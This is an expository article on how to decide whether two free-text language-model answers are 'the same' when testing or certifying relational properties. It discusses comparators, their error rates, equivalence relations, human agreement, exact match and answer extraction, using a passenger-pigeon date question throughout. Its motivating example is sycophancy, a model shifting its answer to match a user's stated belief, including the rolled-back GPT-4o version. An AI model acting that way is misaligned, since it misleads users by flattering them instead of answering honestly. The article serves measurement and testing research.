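# Deciding when two free-text language model answers count as the same

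## Why a rule about two answers needs a test of sameness

A relational specification is a requirement on two runs of the same system. If the two inputs are related in a specified way, the two outputs must also be related in a specified way. Software security has used this idea for years. To show that a program does not leak a password, one compares two runs that differ only in the password and checks that an outsider would see the same thing both times. A single run cannot show this. Computer scientists call such requirements 2-safety properties. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) applies them to neural networks, where a violation again consists of a pair of runs.

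Many complaints about language models concern how two answers compare. A sycophantic model, for example, shifts its answer towards whatever the user seems to believe. OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o in 2025 after users grew frustrated with this behaviour. Each answer may look sensible on its own, so the fault appears only when someone asks the same question with and without the user's opinion and compares the answers.

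Write f for the system, x₁ and x₂ for two inputs, R for the relation between the inputs and S for the relation between the outputs. The specification is then

$$R(x_1, x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; S(f(x_1), f(x_2)).$$

The arrow is logical implication, so the rule applies only to input pairs for which R holds. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models directly on requirements of this form, and they turn the formula into a score: 0 for a pair that satisfies the implication, −1 for a pair that breaks it. S can be a relation other than sameness. For example, if two statements contradict each other, a consistent model should not call both of them true. But S is usually sameness, as it is in the rule against sycophancy. In Pres and colleagues' version of that rule, R holds when two prompts mean the same but reveal different user preferences, and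 S holds when the two answers "are semantically equivalent". Their general definition of a rule that forbids change, a few lines earlier, uses a plain equals sign for S, and the difference matters a great deal for free text.

### Equal labels and equal meanings

Researchers worked out much of the theory of neural network verification on classifiers, which take a picture, say, and return one label from a fixed list. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, write the best-known requirement, robustness, as

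$$d(x^*, x) \le \varepsilon \;\text{ implies }\; f(x^*) = f(x)$$

for one given picture x\* and every other picture x. Here d measures the distance between two pictures and ε is a small threshold, so a tiny change to the picture must not change the label. Fairness takes a similar form: if two inputs differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex, the outputs must be equal. In both cases the output relation is equality of labels, and a computer decides it by looking at two entries in a list. It makes no mistakes in doing so, and nobody would argue with the result.

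When the output is a number, a tolerance serves the same purpose. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies global robustness, which requires that outputs differ by at most δ whenever two inputs differ by at most ε. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues use "relational" only for properties like this one, in which both inputs vary, and treat robustness around one fixed picture as a simpler kind of property. Comparing the two outputs still takes only simple arithmetic.

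Free text offers neither a list nor a number. Suppose one user asks a language model "When did the last passenger pigeon die?" and a second user asks the same question but adds that they think it was 1915. The bird, a captive named Martha, died at the Cincinnati Zoo on 1 September 1914. Four answers the model might give are:

- A: "on 1 September 1914"
- B: "1914"
- C: "1914, though the records are uncertain"
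- D: "you are right, 1915"

No two of these strings are equal, so a rule that demands equal strings condemns all six possible pairs. Three of the pairs contain D, and there the verdict is right, because the date has moved to suit the user. The other three pairs have 1914 on both sides. A model that gives B to the plain question and A to the user with an opinion has supplied a fuller date and conceded nothing, yet string equality puts it in the same class as a model that goes from B to D. (People disagree about some of these pairs too, since C carries a doubt that A lacks.)

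A model can reword an answer without changing its meaning even when the prompt stays the same. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, sent identical prompts to five models ten times each at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should in theory always produce the same text. One task had 250 multiple-choice questions about humorous edits of band and film names. GPT-4o did not produce ten identical strings for any of them, but it chose the same option all ten times on 95.2% of the questions. On 100 college mathematics questions, it again never produced ten identical strings, and it chose the same option every time on only 50.0%. String comparison therefore gives the two tasks the same score, although GPT-4o rarely changed its choice on the first and did so at least once on half the questions in the second. The models are now old, and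 the program that extracted the chosen options relied on many hard-coded rules, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap between the two tasks is large enough to remain meaningful.

The gap is sometimes smaller. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) tested models that answer questions about documents, running each of 500 question-and-text pairs 50 times. By string match, the outputs varied about 1% to 7% of the time. A language model that judged whether the answers were equivalent counted more than 99% as the same, though that figure includes any mistakes the judge made.

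*Consistency in Language Models*, a survey by Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), reports that early studies scored consistency by matching words and that later ones moved to measures of similar meaning. Yet the definition it reports for semantic consistency is f(X) = f(Y) whenever X and Y mean the same. This definition does not say when two outputs count as equal, so anyone applying it has to supply a procedure for deciding that.

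### The comparator and its two errors

A comparator is a procedure that takes two answers, and usually the question as well, and returns "same" or "different". String equality is a comparator, and so is a person or a second language model instructed to judge pairs of answers. Including the question matters because two answers can agree if the user wanted the year, but arguably disagree if the user wanted the day.

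A comparator can return "same" for answers that differ (a false same) or "different" for answers that are the same (a false different). For example, a loose measure of resemblance might produce a false same for "1914" and "1915", which share three of their four digits.

| | Comparator returns "same" | Comparator returns "different" |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are the same (A and B, for the year) | correct | false different |
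| The answers differ (B and D) | false same | correct |

A comparator's sensitivity is the share of truly different pairs that it calls different, and its specificity is the share of truly same pairs that it calls same. Neither rate means much alone, because a comparator that returns "different" for every pair has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

A comparator's sensitivity and specificity alone don't determine how far one can trust a given verdict, because that also depends on how common real differences are. Suppose a comparator has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and it checks 1,000 answer pairs, of which 100 truly differ. It catches 90 of those and misses 10, but it also flags 45 of the 900 pairs that are the same, so a third of its 135 reports are wrong. If the model improves until only 10 pairs in 1,000 truly differ, the same comparator catches 9 and wrongly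 flags about 50, so most of its reports are wrong.

Every published figure on consistency relies on a comparator, even if nobody calls it that. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) put paraphrased questions to 13 models and found conflicting answers in up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases. Before comparing answers, it converted each mathematical answer to a normalised number, so that 0.25 and 1/4 count as equal, and graded each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A model that dates the pigeon's death to 1915 in reply to one wording and to 1916 in reply to another therefore gets the same grade twice, which is a false same. This scheme suits the paper's purpose of measuring how often correctness depends on phrasing. Measuring how often the answer itself changes would require a finer comparator, and would probably show more change on the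 factual questions.

### Looking for faults

How much each error matters depends on how people use the verdicts. One established use is metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique that checks relations between outputs instead of the correctness of any single output. It gets around what testers call the oracle problem, the lack of a practical way to know the right output. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) illustrates this with squaring. Since x² must equal (−x)², a tester can check a program against that rule without knowing the square of any number. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a program that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative. The program should give "The movie is good" and "The movie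 is excellent" the same label, whatever that label is.

The rule has the form of a relational specification, and Cho and colleagues write it with the same arrow. They also note that exact equality does not suit every task. Comparing strings is enough when a task has three possible labels, but free-form question answering requires comparing meaning. In the squaring example, a reported violation always means the program has a fault, whereas in free text it may mean only that the comparator failed.

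Testers call such a report a false positive, but the term refers to the opposite error in work on answer verifiers, which are programs that check a model's answer against a reference answer. False positive rates from the two literatures therefore measure different things. In metamorphic testing, a positive is a reported violation, so when a rule demands the same answer twice, a false positive caused by the comparator is a false different. For a verifier, a positive is an acceptance, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, which is a false same.

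Even within metamorphic testing, the term covers more than comparator errors. Cho and colleagues also count cases in which the altered input no longer meant the same as the original, as when a misspelling rule turned "capital" into "apitpul". In those cases the input relation R had failed, so the comparison of outputs was irrelevant. Some of their rules also require the two answers to differ, for example when the altered input adds a negation. Under those rules, wrongly judging two answers to be the same produces a spurious report.

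For a tester with an ordinary sameness rule, false differents are the worse error because someone has to read the reports they produce. Cho and colleagues judged nearly four in ten of the reports they checked by hand to be spurious, though that figure covers all causes, not only false differents. A false same means the tester misses one bug, which is a loss, but testing doesn't guarantee that no bugs remain.

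### Promising their absence

A certificate is a guarantee, and there are two kinds. A proof certificate is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. In one approach, described by Xie and colleagues, a program translates the network and the property into a single logical formula, and a solver searches for an input that makes the formula false. If no such input exists, the property holds for the whole set. If one exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample. For a property of two runs, the verifier treats the network and a copy of it as one larger system. A faster method, which Fukuda and colleagues build on, computes for each layer a range that is certain to contain the difference between the two copies, and carries these ranges through to the output. The ranges are wider than necessary, so the method sometimes raises false alarms. For a classifier, running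 the network on the suspect pair of inputs shows whether an alarm is real. A language model instead produces two texts, and only a comparator can determine whether they mean the same thing.

A proof covers every pair of inputs in the set, so if the comparator rejects a single harmless pair, the claim is false and no proof can exist, however well the model behaves. With string equality as the comparator, a model that moves from B to A even once can never be certified against sycophancy. A false "same" is worse, because the proof may succeed, and be valid for the comparator's outputs, even though the model has moved from 1914 to 1915 for some prompt in the set. Anyone who reads the certificate as a guarantee about the model's answers is then relying on a false guarantee. "Means the same" is also hard to express in a formula. For properties that nobody can write in logic, Xie and colleagues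 propose putting a second neural network inside the specification.

A statistical certificate is a confidence bound, computed from random samples, on how often a property holds over a stated distribution of prompts. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lumos* that this is the practical option for modern language models, because proof methods that work from a network's internals do not scale to them, lose too much precision, and need access to parameters that companies keep private. A claim about every prompt would also usually be false, since some failures are inevitable in so large a space of prompts.

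In the procedure that Chaudhary and colleagues describe, one draws N prompts independently from the distribution, runs the model on each, and counts the k cases in which it behaves as desired. One then uses N and k to compute an interval for the true rate, usually the Clopper–Pearson interval, which at 95% confidence contains the true rate at least 95% of the time. For sycophancy, each draw would be a question in two versions, with and without the user's opinion. If the comparator returns "same" for 990 of 1,000 such pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%. This result concerns the distribution as a whole and gives no assurance about any particular question or about questions from another source.

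The 990 counts the pairs that the comparator judged the same. Suppose that 30 of these are false sames and that the 10 reported differences are all real. The model then kept its answer in only 960 of the 1,000 pairs, or 96%, well below the bottom of the interval. More samples would only tighten the interval around the wrong number. False differents lower the count. If they are the only errors, the certified rate is lower than it should be but still a valid lower bound.

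## What it can mean for two answers to be the same

Calling a comparator's verdict a false same assumes that the two answers differ. Whether they do depends on what "the same" means. The phrase can refer to several relations, which group the four answers about the last passenger pigeon differently.

A less literal standard than string equality is sameness of truth conditions, under which two answers match if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. "1 September 1914" and "September 1st, 1914" match. A and B do not match, because B would still be true if Martha had died in March 1914. C adds a claim about the records, so on a strict reading it differs from B too. Truth conditions therefore separate all four answers, as string equality does, though for a better reason.

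Most people who ask when the bird died would be content with the year. For them, A, B and C give the same answer and D gives a different one. A rule against sycophancy has to count confidence as part of the answer if it is meant to catch a model that becomes less sure of a well-documented date whenever a user disagrees. Such a model is already giving way a little, but a rule that compares only the year would treat a move from B to C as harmless. Under the loosest relation, two answers are the same if both are acceptable replies.

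| Relation | A and B | B and C | B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same string | different | different | different |
| Same truth conditions | different | different | different |
| Same year, equal confidence | same | different | different |
| Same year, whatever the hedging | same | same | different |
| Both acceptable | same | same | different |

The last two rows agree only because the pigeon question has a single right year.

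### Two correct answers can differ

Many questions have several right answers. Cho and colleagues encountered this in relation extraction, the task of naming the relation between two people or things mentioned in a text. "Son" and "successor" are both right for Charles I and Charles II, as are "singer" and "author" for David Bowie and "Space Oddity". But "son" and "successor" do not mean the same thing, since a king can succeed someone other than his father.

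Cho and colleagues traced 24% of the spurious reports in relation extraction to cases of this kind. They were looking for faulty answers, and neither "son" nor "successor" is faulty, so they counted the report as a false alarm. The same report would be accurate under a rule that irrelevant changes to the prompt must not change the answer, because the model did change its answer.

"Both acceptable" has other drawbacks as an output relation. It requires knowing which answers are acceptable, which brings back the oracle problem. It also fails a model that repeats a wrong answer word for word, such as "1915", because neither reply is acceptable. Comparing the answers' grades instead of requiring both to pass fixes this. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, mentions such a relation, in which two texts are equivalent if a language model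 gives them identical scores, and points out that it needs a reference answer. Like the grades that Faghih and colleagues used, it also groups different wrong answers together.

### Equivalence relations

Mathematicians call a relation ~ an equivalence relation if it meets three conditions for all a, b and c:

- Reflexivity: a ~ a.
- Symmetry: if a ~ b, then b ~ a.
- Transitivity: if a ~ b and b ~ c, then a ~ c.

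"Both acceptable" fails the first condition, as the repeated "1915" showed. The conditions matter because equivalence relations, and only they, sort any collection of answers into groups that do not overlap. Without an equivalence relation, a sentence such as "the model gave three different answers" has no definite meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) rely on such groups in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They ask a model the same question several times, group the replies by meaning, and measure how widely the replies are spread across the groups. A wide spread suggests that the model is making its answer up.

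Sameness of truth conditions is an equivalence relation, and the proof is short. For each answer a, let T(a) be the set of all circumstances in which a is true, and define

$$a \sim b \quad\text{if and only if}\quad T(a) = T(b).$$

Every set equals itself, so a ~ a. If T(a) = T(b), then T(b) = T(a), which gives symmetry. If T(a) = T(b) and T(b) = T(c), then T(a) = T(c), which gives transitivity.

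Liu proves a proposition of this kind for the relation "a is true if and only if b is true". If this refers only to what is actually true, then "Martha died in 1914" and "Paris is in France" count as equivalent, because both are true. This relation still meets the three conditions for an equivalence relation, but so does one that calls every pair of answers the same, so meeting them doesn't show that a relation captures meaning.

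The proof relies only on each answer having exactly one set T(a), so it also works for any other feature that assigns each answer exactly one value. For example, "states the same year" and "states the same year with the same confidence" are both equivalence relations. Anyone who can name the feature that matters can therefore use it to define an equivalence relation.

Entailment gives another way to define sameness. Answer a entails answer b if a reader who accepts a would also accept b, which means that every circumstance in T(a) is also in T(b). If each answer entails the other, T(a) and T(b) are equal. Farquhar and colleagues group answers by this two-way test, which McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) call strict entailment in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. Two-way entailment is guaranteed to meet the three conditions, but a program that only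 estimates entailment can break any of them.

### Why one-way entailment is not enough

Two-way entailment often seems too strict. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" the other times. Their method put these answers into separate groups and so wrongly rated the model as uncertain. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes two correct lists of mammal traits that failed the test because one of them added "like humans and dogs".

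The natural remedy is to require less than entailment in both directions. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) argues that two responses need not entail each other when one only adds information and the relevant content is the same. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) states such a rule, which it credits to Farquhar and colleagues: at least one answer must entail the other, and the two must not contradict each other.

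The looser rule is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. If we add a fifth answer, "2 September 1914", to the list, the rule counts both that date and "1 September 1914" as the same as "1914", because each entails it. But the two full dates contradict each other. The rule's ban on contradiction does not help, because "1914" contradicts neither date and the conflict appears only when someone compares the two full dates.

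This can mislead a tester in an ordinary setup. Suppose the tester asks a model the plain question, then twenty reworded versions, and compares each new answer with the first. If the first answer was "1914", every date in that year passes, so the tester may conclude that all the users got the same answer even if some got conflicting dates. A vaguer first answer lets more conflicting answers pass. "Early in the twentieth century" follows from both "1914" and "1915", so it matches both A and D.

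Grouping methods can hide the problem. *VISTA* (2026), which audits models that take both pictures and text, draws a link between every two answers that match and then treats everything connected by links as one group. This makes the final grouping transitive whatever the matching rule was. Under the looser rule a single "1914" would pull both September dates into one group. (Methods that add answers to groups one at a time have a different weakness, since the groups can depend on the order in which the answers arrive.)

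### The question and the grain

An answer such as "1914" is true or false only when joined to a question, which is one reason a comparator needs the question as an input. The question can change the verdict in either direction. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) note that "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" are equivalent replies to "What types of teachers are retiring the most?" but would not be if the question had been about schools. OATML, the Oxford research group of Farquhar and colleagues, describes the opposite case in the blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which accompanies their work. Their system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same, but they are different answers to a question about which part of the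 body encephalitis inflames.

Whether two answers are the same can depend on when the question is asked. Bulian and colleagues point out that "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are equivalent answers to "When were the last Olympics?" only if the question is asked in June 2022.

Bulian and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict whether people would accept one answer in place of another. It agreed with the human labels on 89.27% of pairs when given only the two answers, and on 90.70% when also given the question. The gain from adding the question is small, probably because most pairs of short factual answers can be judged without it. The gain would presumably be larger on pairs chosen to be difficult.

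Some questions have more than one reading. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives an example based on a passage about the rulers of Silesia. After a question about Bohemia, the user asks "What other state ruled it?", and Greater Moravia, the early Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire are all defensible replies, depending on which period the user has in mind. If a model answers Greater Moravia in one run and the Holy Roman Empire in another, the two answers are consistent because they fit different readings of the question. The specification must define whether this counts as a change of answer before anyone compares outputs.

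The same goes for grain, meaning how fine a distinction counts. "When did the last passenger pigeon die?" does not show whether the user wants the day or the year, and neither do the two answers. Farquhar and colleagues say that separating the day from the year in the BSkyB case would have been correct in some contexts but was probably irrelevant in theirs. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to choose. Requiring the two answers to name the same year puts A, B and C together, while requiring them to give the same date with the same precision separates A from B.

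People who do not openly choose how finely to distinguish answers tend to make that choice in passing. The entailment prompt in *VISTA* includes the instruction "Ignore differences in wording or detail level". This makes the comparison coarse, and it leaves the judging model to decide whether the day of a death is a detail or part of the main claim.

The definition of sameness can change a result substantially. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared reviews by people and by AI systems of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. To decide when two critical comments were the same, they split each comment into its target (the part of the paper it concerns), its criticism and its evidence. Two comments might both concern Figure 2, for instance, with one complaining about missing error bars and the other about the colours. Kim and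 colleagues counted comments as similar if they shared both target and criticism, even if the evidence differed, a definition they based on how the scientists in the study talked about overlap. Under that definition, three AI reviewers together raised 46.3% of the human reviewers' points. For the same reviews, the figure would have been 83.0% if sharing a target had been enough.

Bulian and colleagues avoid fixing a level of detail by using an asymmetric definition. One answer can replace another if it contains at least the same relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. A can therefore replace B, but B can replace A only if the day was not important. This makes sense for marking an answer against a reference, where the two have different roles. In a relational specification neither answer is the reference, so the writer would have to choose one, perhaps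 the reply to the plain question, and accept that a more detailed reply passes in one direction and fails in the other.

Tolerating extra detail also risks accepting detail that is wrong. Bulian and colleagues trained their network only on answers copied from a passage of text. In a small experiment with models that write their own answers, the network generally accepted replies that added specifics, such as a more precise date, even when the passage did not support those details. A comparator that did the same would accept "2 September 1914" in place of "1914".

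### How far people agree

No comparator can match everyone's judgement if people disagree about which answers are the same. Bulian and colleagues collected over 23,000 human judgements on pairs of reference and model answers, leaving out pairs that matched exactly. They kept the word "equivalence" out of the instructions because raters might interpret it differently. An early version asked whether the second answer could replace the first, which often confused raters. The final version asked whether the second answer would give someone asking the question at least the same information as the first, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous.

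About 2,500 of the pairs had more than one rating. On over 88% of these all the raters agreed, and two ratings picked at random for the same pair agreed 92% of the time. Raw agreement can flatter raters, since two people who guess will also agree fairly often. Chance-corrected measures allow for this with the formula

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Raters called 55% of the pairs equivalent, so chance alone would give about 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%, and the formula then gives 0.84. Bulian and colleagues report the same value for Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure. Zero on this scale means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so people did well, at least on short answers taken from Wikipedia passages.

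Newer figures vary more. *CLEV* (2025) had people mark free-form answers from several language models against reference answers. Chance-corrected agreement (κ) reached 0.996 for one model on one set of questions but fell to 0.456 in another case. The paper attributes the low value to the "kappa paradox", in which κ is low despite high raw agreement because nearly all items belong in one class. Suppose two raters label 100 answer pairs. Both say "same" for 94 pairs and "different" for 2, and they split on the other 4, two each way. They agree on 96% of the pairs, but chance agreement is 92.3%, so κ is only 0.48.

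A low κ deserves attention when the labels are for a relational specification, even if raw agreement is high. A model that behaves well gives mostly matching pairs, so the labels will be lopsided, and the specification exists to find the rare differences. In the example above, at least one rater called 6 pairs different, but both did so for only 2 of them. Many people treat the low κ as a statistical nuisance. When pairs of scientists judged whether a reviewer's criticism was correct, Kim and colleagues found raw agreement of 85.8% and a κ of 0.28, so they relied on a different measure that is less sensitive to this imbalance.

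*BLUEX v2* (2026), a set of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, reports 94.5% agreement and a κ of 0.820 between two people judging whether an answer met each item on a marking scheme. That is a narrower task than comparing two answers. None of these studies had people compare two answers from one model to related prompts. Agreement on that task could be lower, because neither answer would be a trusted reference, and differences in confidence, which hardly matter in marking, might matter a great deal.

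### What accuracy means when people disagree

A comparator's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it matches the human labels, so it depends on whose labels are used. In *BLUEX v2*, the model judge agreed with one human marker on 89.5% of the items and with the other on 87.0%. *BLUEX v2* treats the agreement between the two markers as the practical ceiling for its method. Lecture slides from UMass Amherst describe this as the conventional view, but raise the question of whether a system could score higher.

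A comparator could match the raters' labels more often than two raters match each other, if raters disagree only because they make mistakes. Suppose that every pair of answers has a right label and that raters make mistakes independently, each being right with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Bulian and colleagues observed 92% agreement, which gives a q of about 95.8%. A perfect comparator would therefore match a single rater's labels 95.8% of the time, and the majority vote of three raters about 99.5% of the time. On these assumptions, if the labels came from such a vote, the 90.70% that Bulian and colleagues' network achieved leaves almost nine points of room for improvement, rather than the little more than one point left if agreement between raters is treated as the ceiling, as it conventionally is.

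But raters often disagree about sameness because they apply different grains, not because one of them has slipped. One rater thinks the day of Martha's death is important information and another thinks it is clutter. A majority vote between them shows only which grain is more popular, so a comparator that consistently applies the less popular grain will score badly against such labels, even if the specification calls for that grain. Adding raters will not fix this, but writing the grain into their instructions will, because they will then all judge the same relation and the remaining disagreements will mostly be slips or hard cases.

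Even then, a single accuracy figure doesn't show which pairs the comparator gets wrong. Failing on B and D, where nobody hesitates, is much worse than failing on B and C, where thoughtful people disagree. Someone testing a comparator can distinguish the two kinds of failure by reporting sensitivity and specificity on the pairs on which all raters agreed, and reporting the disputed pairs separately.

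## Exact match and answer extraction

Exact match counts two answers as the same only if their strings are identical. It rejects many harmless rewordings, as with the answers about the passenger pigeon. But it is useful for proofs because a requirement on strings is already a requirement on the numbers a model computes, so the verifier doesn't need a second network to judge meaning.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, which is what temperature 0 means, it appends the token with the highest score and repeats until the highest score belongs to a special end marker. Suppose the reply to prompt x₁ is the token sequence y₁, …, y_T, with the end marker last. Write z_v(x, y_{<t}) for the score of token v at position t, after prompt x and the first t − 1 tokens of that sequence.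 Leaving ties aside, the reply to x₂ is the same string exactly when

$$z_{y_t}(x_2, y_{<t}) \;>\; z_v(x_2, y_{<t}) \quad\text{for every } t = 1,\dots,T \text{ and every } v \neq y_t.$$

We can check this one position at a time. At the first position, the inequalities mean that the model picks y₁, so the second reply also begins with y₁. Because the two replies share their first token, the scores the model computes at position 2 are the ones in the formula, and it picks y₂. The same reasoning applies at each later position, up to the end marker. If any inequality fails, the two replies first differ at the earliest position where one fails.

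Because the sequence y is fixed, the verifier doesn't have to analyze how text is generated. The requirement splits into T classification problems, each with the vocabulary as its labels. A ten-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives just under a million inequalities, of the kind that verifiers already check for image classifiers. To certify a set of second prompts, such as the pigeon question followed by any of 50 user opinions, the verifier must show that the inequalities hold for every prompt in the set. If x₁ varies too, y changes with it, and each possible reply becomes a separate case. The obstacle, as for other proofs about large language models, is the size of the network.

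Exact match very rarely counts two different answers as the same. Suppose one user believes that the last passenger pigeon died in 1914, another believes that it died in 1915, and the model replies "You are right" to both. The strings are identical, but the answers contradict each other. If sycophancy were ruled out by proving that the strings are equal, this model would pass even though it agrees with whatever each user believes. To prevent this, the specification can require replies that make sense without the prompt, or compare every reply with the reply to the question asked without a stated belief.

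### Why one prompt can give two strings

In a 2025 article, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained why replies can still vary at temperature 0, as they did for Atil and colleagues.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in one batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The last digits of the token scores therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this can reverse their ranking, and all the text after that point may differ.

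Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculation routines so that results no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

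The inequalities above assume exact arithmetic, but adding a margin extends them to real hardware. Suppose rounding can move any score by at most η. In the worst case the winning score falls by η while a rival rises by η, so the winner is safe if it leads by more than 2η at every position. A proof with this margin covers every batch size, whereas without it rounding might make the server's output differ from what was proved.

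Longer answers are more likely to fail an exact match. If each token had a 0.1% chance of switching, a ten-token answer would come out unchanged 99% of the time and a 1,000-token answer only about 37% of the time. Real chances vary widely from token to token, because the most likely token is usually well ahead of the alternatives. Exact match is therefore reasonable for comparing dates but useless for comparing essays.

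Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding so that differences between paraphrases would reflect the model and not sampling noise. Greedy decoding removes sampling noise but not batch effects, and four of their 13 models run on OpenAI servers that no outside researcher controls. They compared grades and normalised numbers, which hides much of the remaining noise. Anyone who compares strings needs a baseline, which takes only a second run of each prompt. If two runs of the plain question give different replies in 3% of cases, a 4% difference between replies to the plain question and replies to the question with an opinion is weak evidence of sycophancy.

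### Normalisation and word overlap

Most programs that compare strings normalize them first. A common method in question answering lowercases the text and deletes punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the", so "The Cincinnati Zoo." matches "cincinnati zoo".

The recipe leaves many harmless differences in place. "On 1 September 1914" still differs from "1 September 1914" because the recipe keeps "on", and "September 1st, 1914" differs from both. A programmer can add more rules, but each rule that helps match equivalent answers may also match answers that mean different things. Deleting punctuation turns 1.5 into 15 and -5 into 5, and deleting articles turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin".

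A softer approach scores how many words two answers share. Let the answers have m and n words, of which s are common to both. The shared words make up s/m of the first answer and s/n of the second, fractions that are called precision and recall. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{s}{m} \cdot \frac{s}{n}}{\frac{s}{m} + \frac{s}{n}} = \frac{2s}{m+n}.$$

The score runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for the same words in any order. A pair of answers counts as the same if it scores above a chosen threshold. The word counts in the table below leave out "the".

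| First answer | Second answer | F1 | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 1914 | 2 September 1914 | 4/6 = 0.67 | yes |
| 1 September 1914 | 1914 | 2/4 = 0.50 | no |
| 1914 | 1914, though the records are uncertain | 2/6 = 0.33 | no |
| The last passenger pigeon died at the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914 | The last passenger pigeon died at the Cincinnati Zoo in 1915 | 16/18 = 0.89 | yes |

No threshold fixes this, because both conflicting pairs score higher than both harmless ones. Any threshold low enough to accept "1914" as a match for the full date also accepts the wrong day. Two answers of n words that differ in a single word score (n − 1)/n, so a one-word contradiction lowers the score less in longer answers. Extra detail lowers the score even when it is correct.

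Matching with a threshold is also not transitive. At 0.6, "1 September 1914" matches "2 September 1914", which matches "2 September 1915", but the first and last share only one word in three and score 0.33. Groups built from such matches can contain dates a year apart.

F1 remains in use because it takes almost no compute. Saparina and Lapata used it as the reward when they trained a model to list several readings of an ambiguous question, and found it an effective training signal. They considered it less reliable than a model judge for the final evaluation and also reported a judge's scores. The standard metric for their question-answering data compares each prediction with three reference wordings and keeps the highest score, which reduces the penalty for harmless rewording. A tester could copy this by sampling several replies to the plain question and accepting a match with any of them.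 This would wrongly count more changed answers as the same, because each extra reply gives a changed answer another chance to match.

### Extracting a short answer

The other way to deal with rewording is to ignore most of the text. Answer extraction applies a function g that turns a whole reply into a short answer, and the output relation becomes

$$g(f(x_1)) = g(f(x_2)).$$

Like any relation that checks whether one feature is the same in both answers, matching extracted answers is an equivalence relation, whatever the extraction function g does. Extraction can also make a comparison work when string equality on the full answers fails, as it did for Atil and colleagues' questions about edited names.

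The simplest kind of answer extraction relies on a fixed format. The model is prompted to put its final answer in a marked place, such as the box command of the typesetting language LaTeX, and a program reads only that part. Without such an instruction, the program has to search for a pattern, such as the words after "the answer is" or the last number in the text. Patterns can easily pick out the wrong text. Taking the last number from "it was 1914, not 1915" gives 1915, and taking the first number from "on 1 September 1914" gives 1.

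The specification has to state what happens when the program finds no answer. If g returns an empty string for both replies, a plain equality test declares them the same, so a model that stops following the format would pass every test. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to reason in many subjects, gives a reply with no recognisable final answer a reward of −0.5, and a reply that passes the check a reward of 1 minus a length penalty. For a certificate, the cautious choice is to count any failed extraction as "different".

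Multiple choice takes this furthest, because the answer is one letter from a short list. If the model must write the letter first and may write only letters, four options reduce the million inequalities to three, and the problem has the same form as one for an image classifier with four labels. This advantage is lost if the model reasons before it chooses, because the reasoning text varies between prompts and a verifier has to cover all the forms it might take. Pattern matching can fail even when the answer is a letter, as Ma and colleagues found when replies gave the text of the right option instead.

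### Comparing mathematical expressions

A program can use algebra to compare mathematical answers whose strings differ. A symbolic checker extracts the final answer from each text, parses it into an expression, subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. For example, it can match (1 − p²)/3 with (−p² + 1)/3. For numerical answers, it can compute both values and accept a small difference between them.

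No symbolic checker can always tell whether two expressions are equal. The mathematician Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no program can decide, for every expression built from ordinary functions such as sines and exponentials, whether it equals zero. A practical checker has to stop at some point, and if it hasn't found a match by then, it returns "different". Symbolic checkers therefore mark equal answers as different much more often than they mark different answers as equal.

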